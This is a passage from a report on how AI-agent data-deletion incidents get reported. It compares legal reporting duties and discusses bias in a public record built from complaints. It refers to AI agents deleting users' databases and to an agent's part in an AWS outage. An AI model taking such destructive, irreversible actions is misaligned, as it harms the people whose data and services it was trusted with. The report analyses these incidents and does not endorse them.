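| AI Act, Article 55 | The model's developer | Probably not | Yes, with a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer | No | Only a short description of the incident |
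| New York's RAISE Act | The model's developer | No | Only a short description of the incident |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The rental companies | Probably | No |
| OECD framework | Anyone who chooses to | Probably | No separate heading for it |

Article 55 is the only one of these rules that requires a full account of the cause, and it probably doesn't apply. The GDPR probably does apply, but the resulting notification would look like one for any other accidental loss of data.

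### A record built from complaints

The public record therefore depends almost entirely on victims posting about their incidents. None of the deletions described earlier is known to have become public through a report to a regulator. Such reports tend to stay private. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public-records law, and data-protection authorities don't generally publish the notifications they receive.

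People with an audience are more likely to have their losses noticed. Of the ten AI Incident Database records compared earlier, three concern losses reported by investors (Lemkin, Davidov and Shumer), who surely make up a much smaller share of the people using agents. A user with few followers can describe an equally bad loss on a support forum without any journalist noticing.

Large companies are probably underrepresented because they have lawyers, customers to reassure and often a commercial relationship with the agent's vendor. Kiro's part in the AWS outage became public because employees spoke to the Financial Times. Crane was unusual in describing his own company's loss while its customers were still affected.

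Like the bug reports discussed earlier, public complaints leave out damage that nobody notices and most losses that a backup quickly repairs. A developer who approved the bad command may be too embarrassed to post about it, although Grigorev did post.

National authorities could correct some of these biases by asking on their breach forms whether an AI agent carried out the deletion. The answers would cover firms that never post about such incidents, but would miss private users and any database without personal data.
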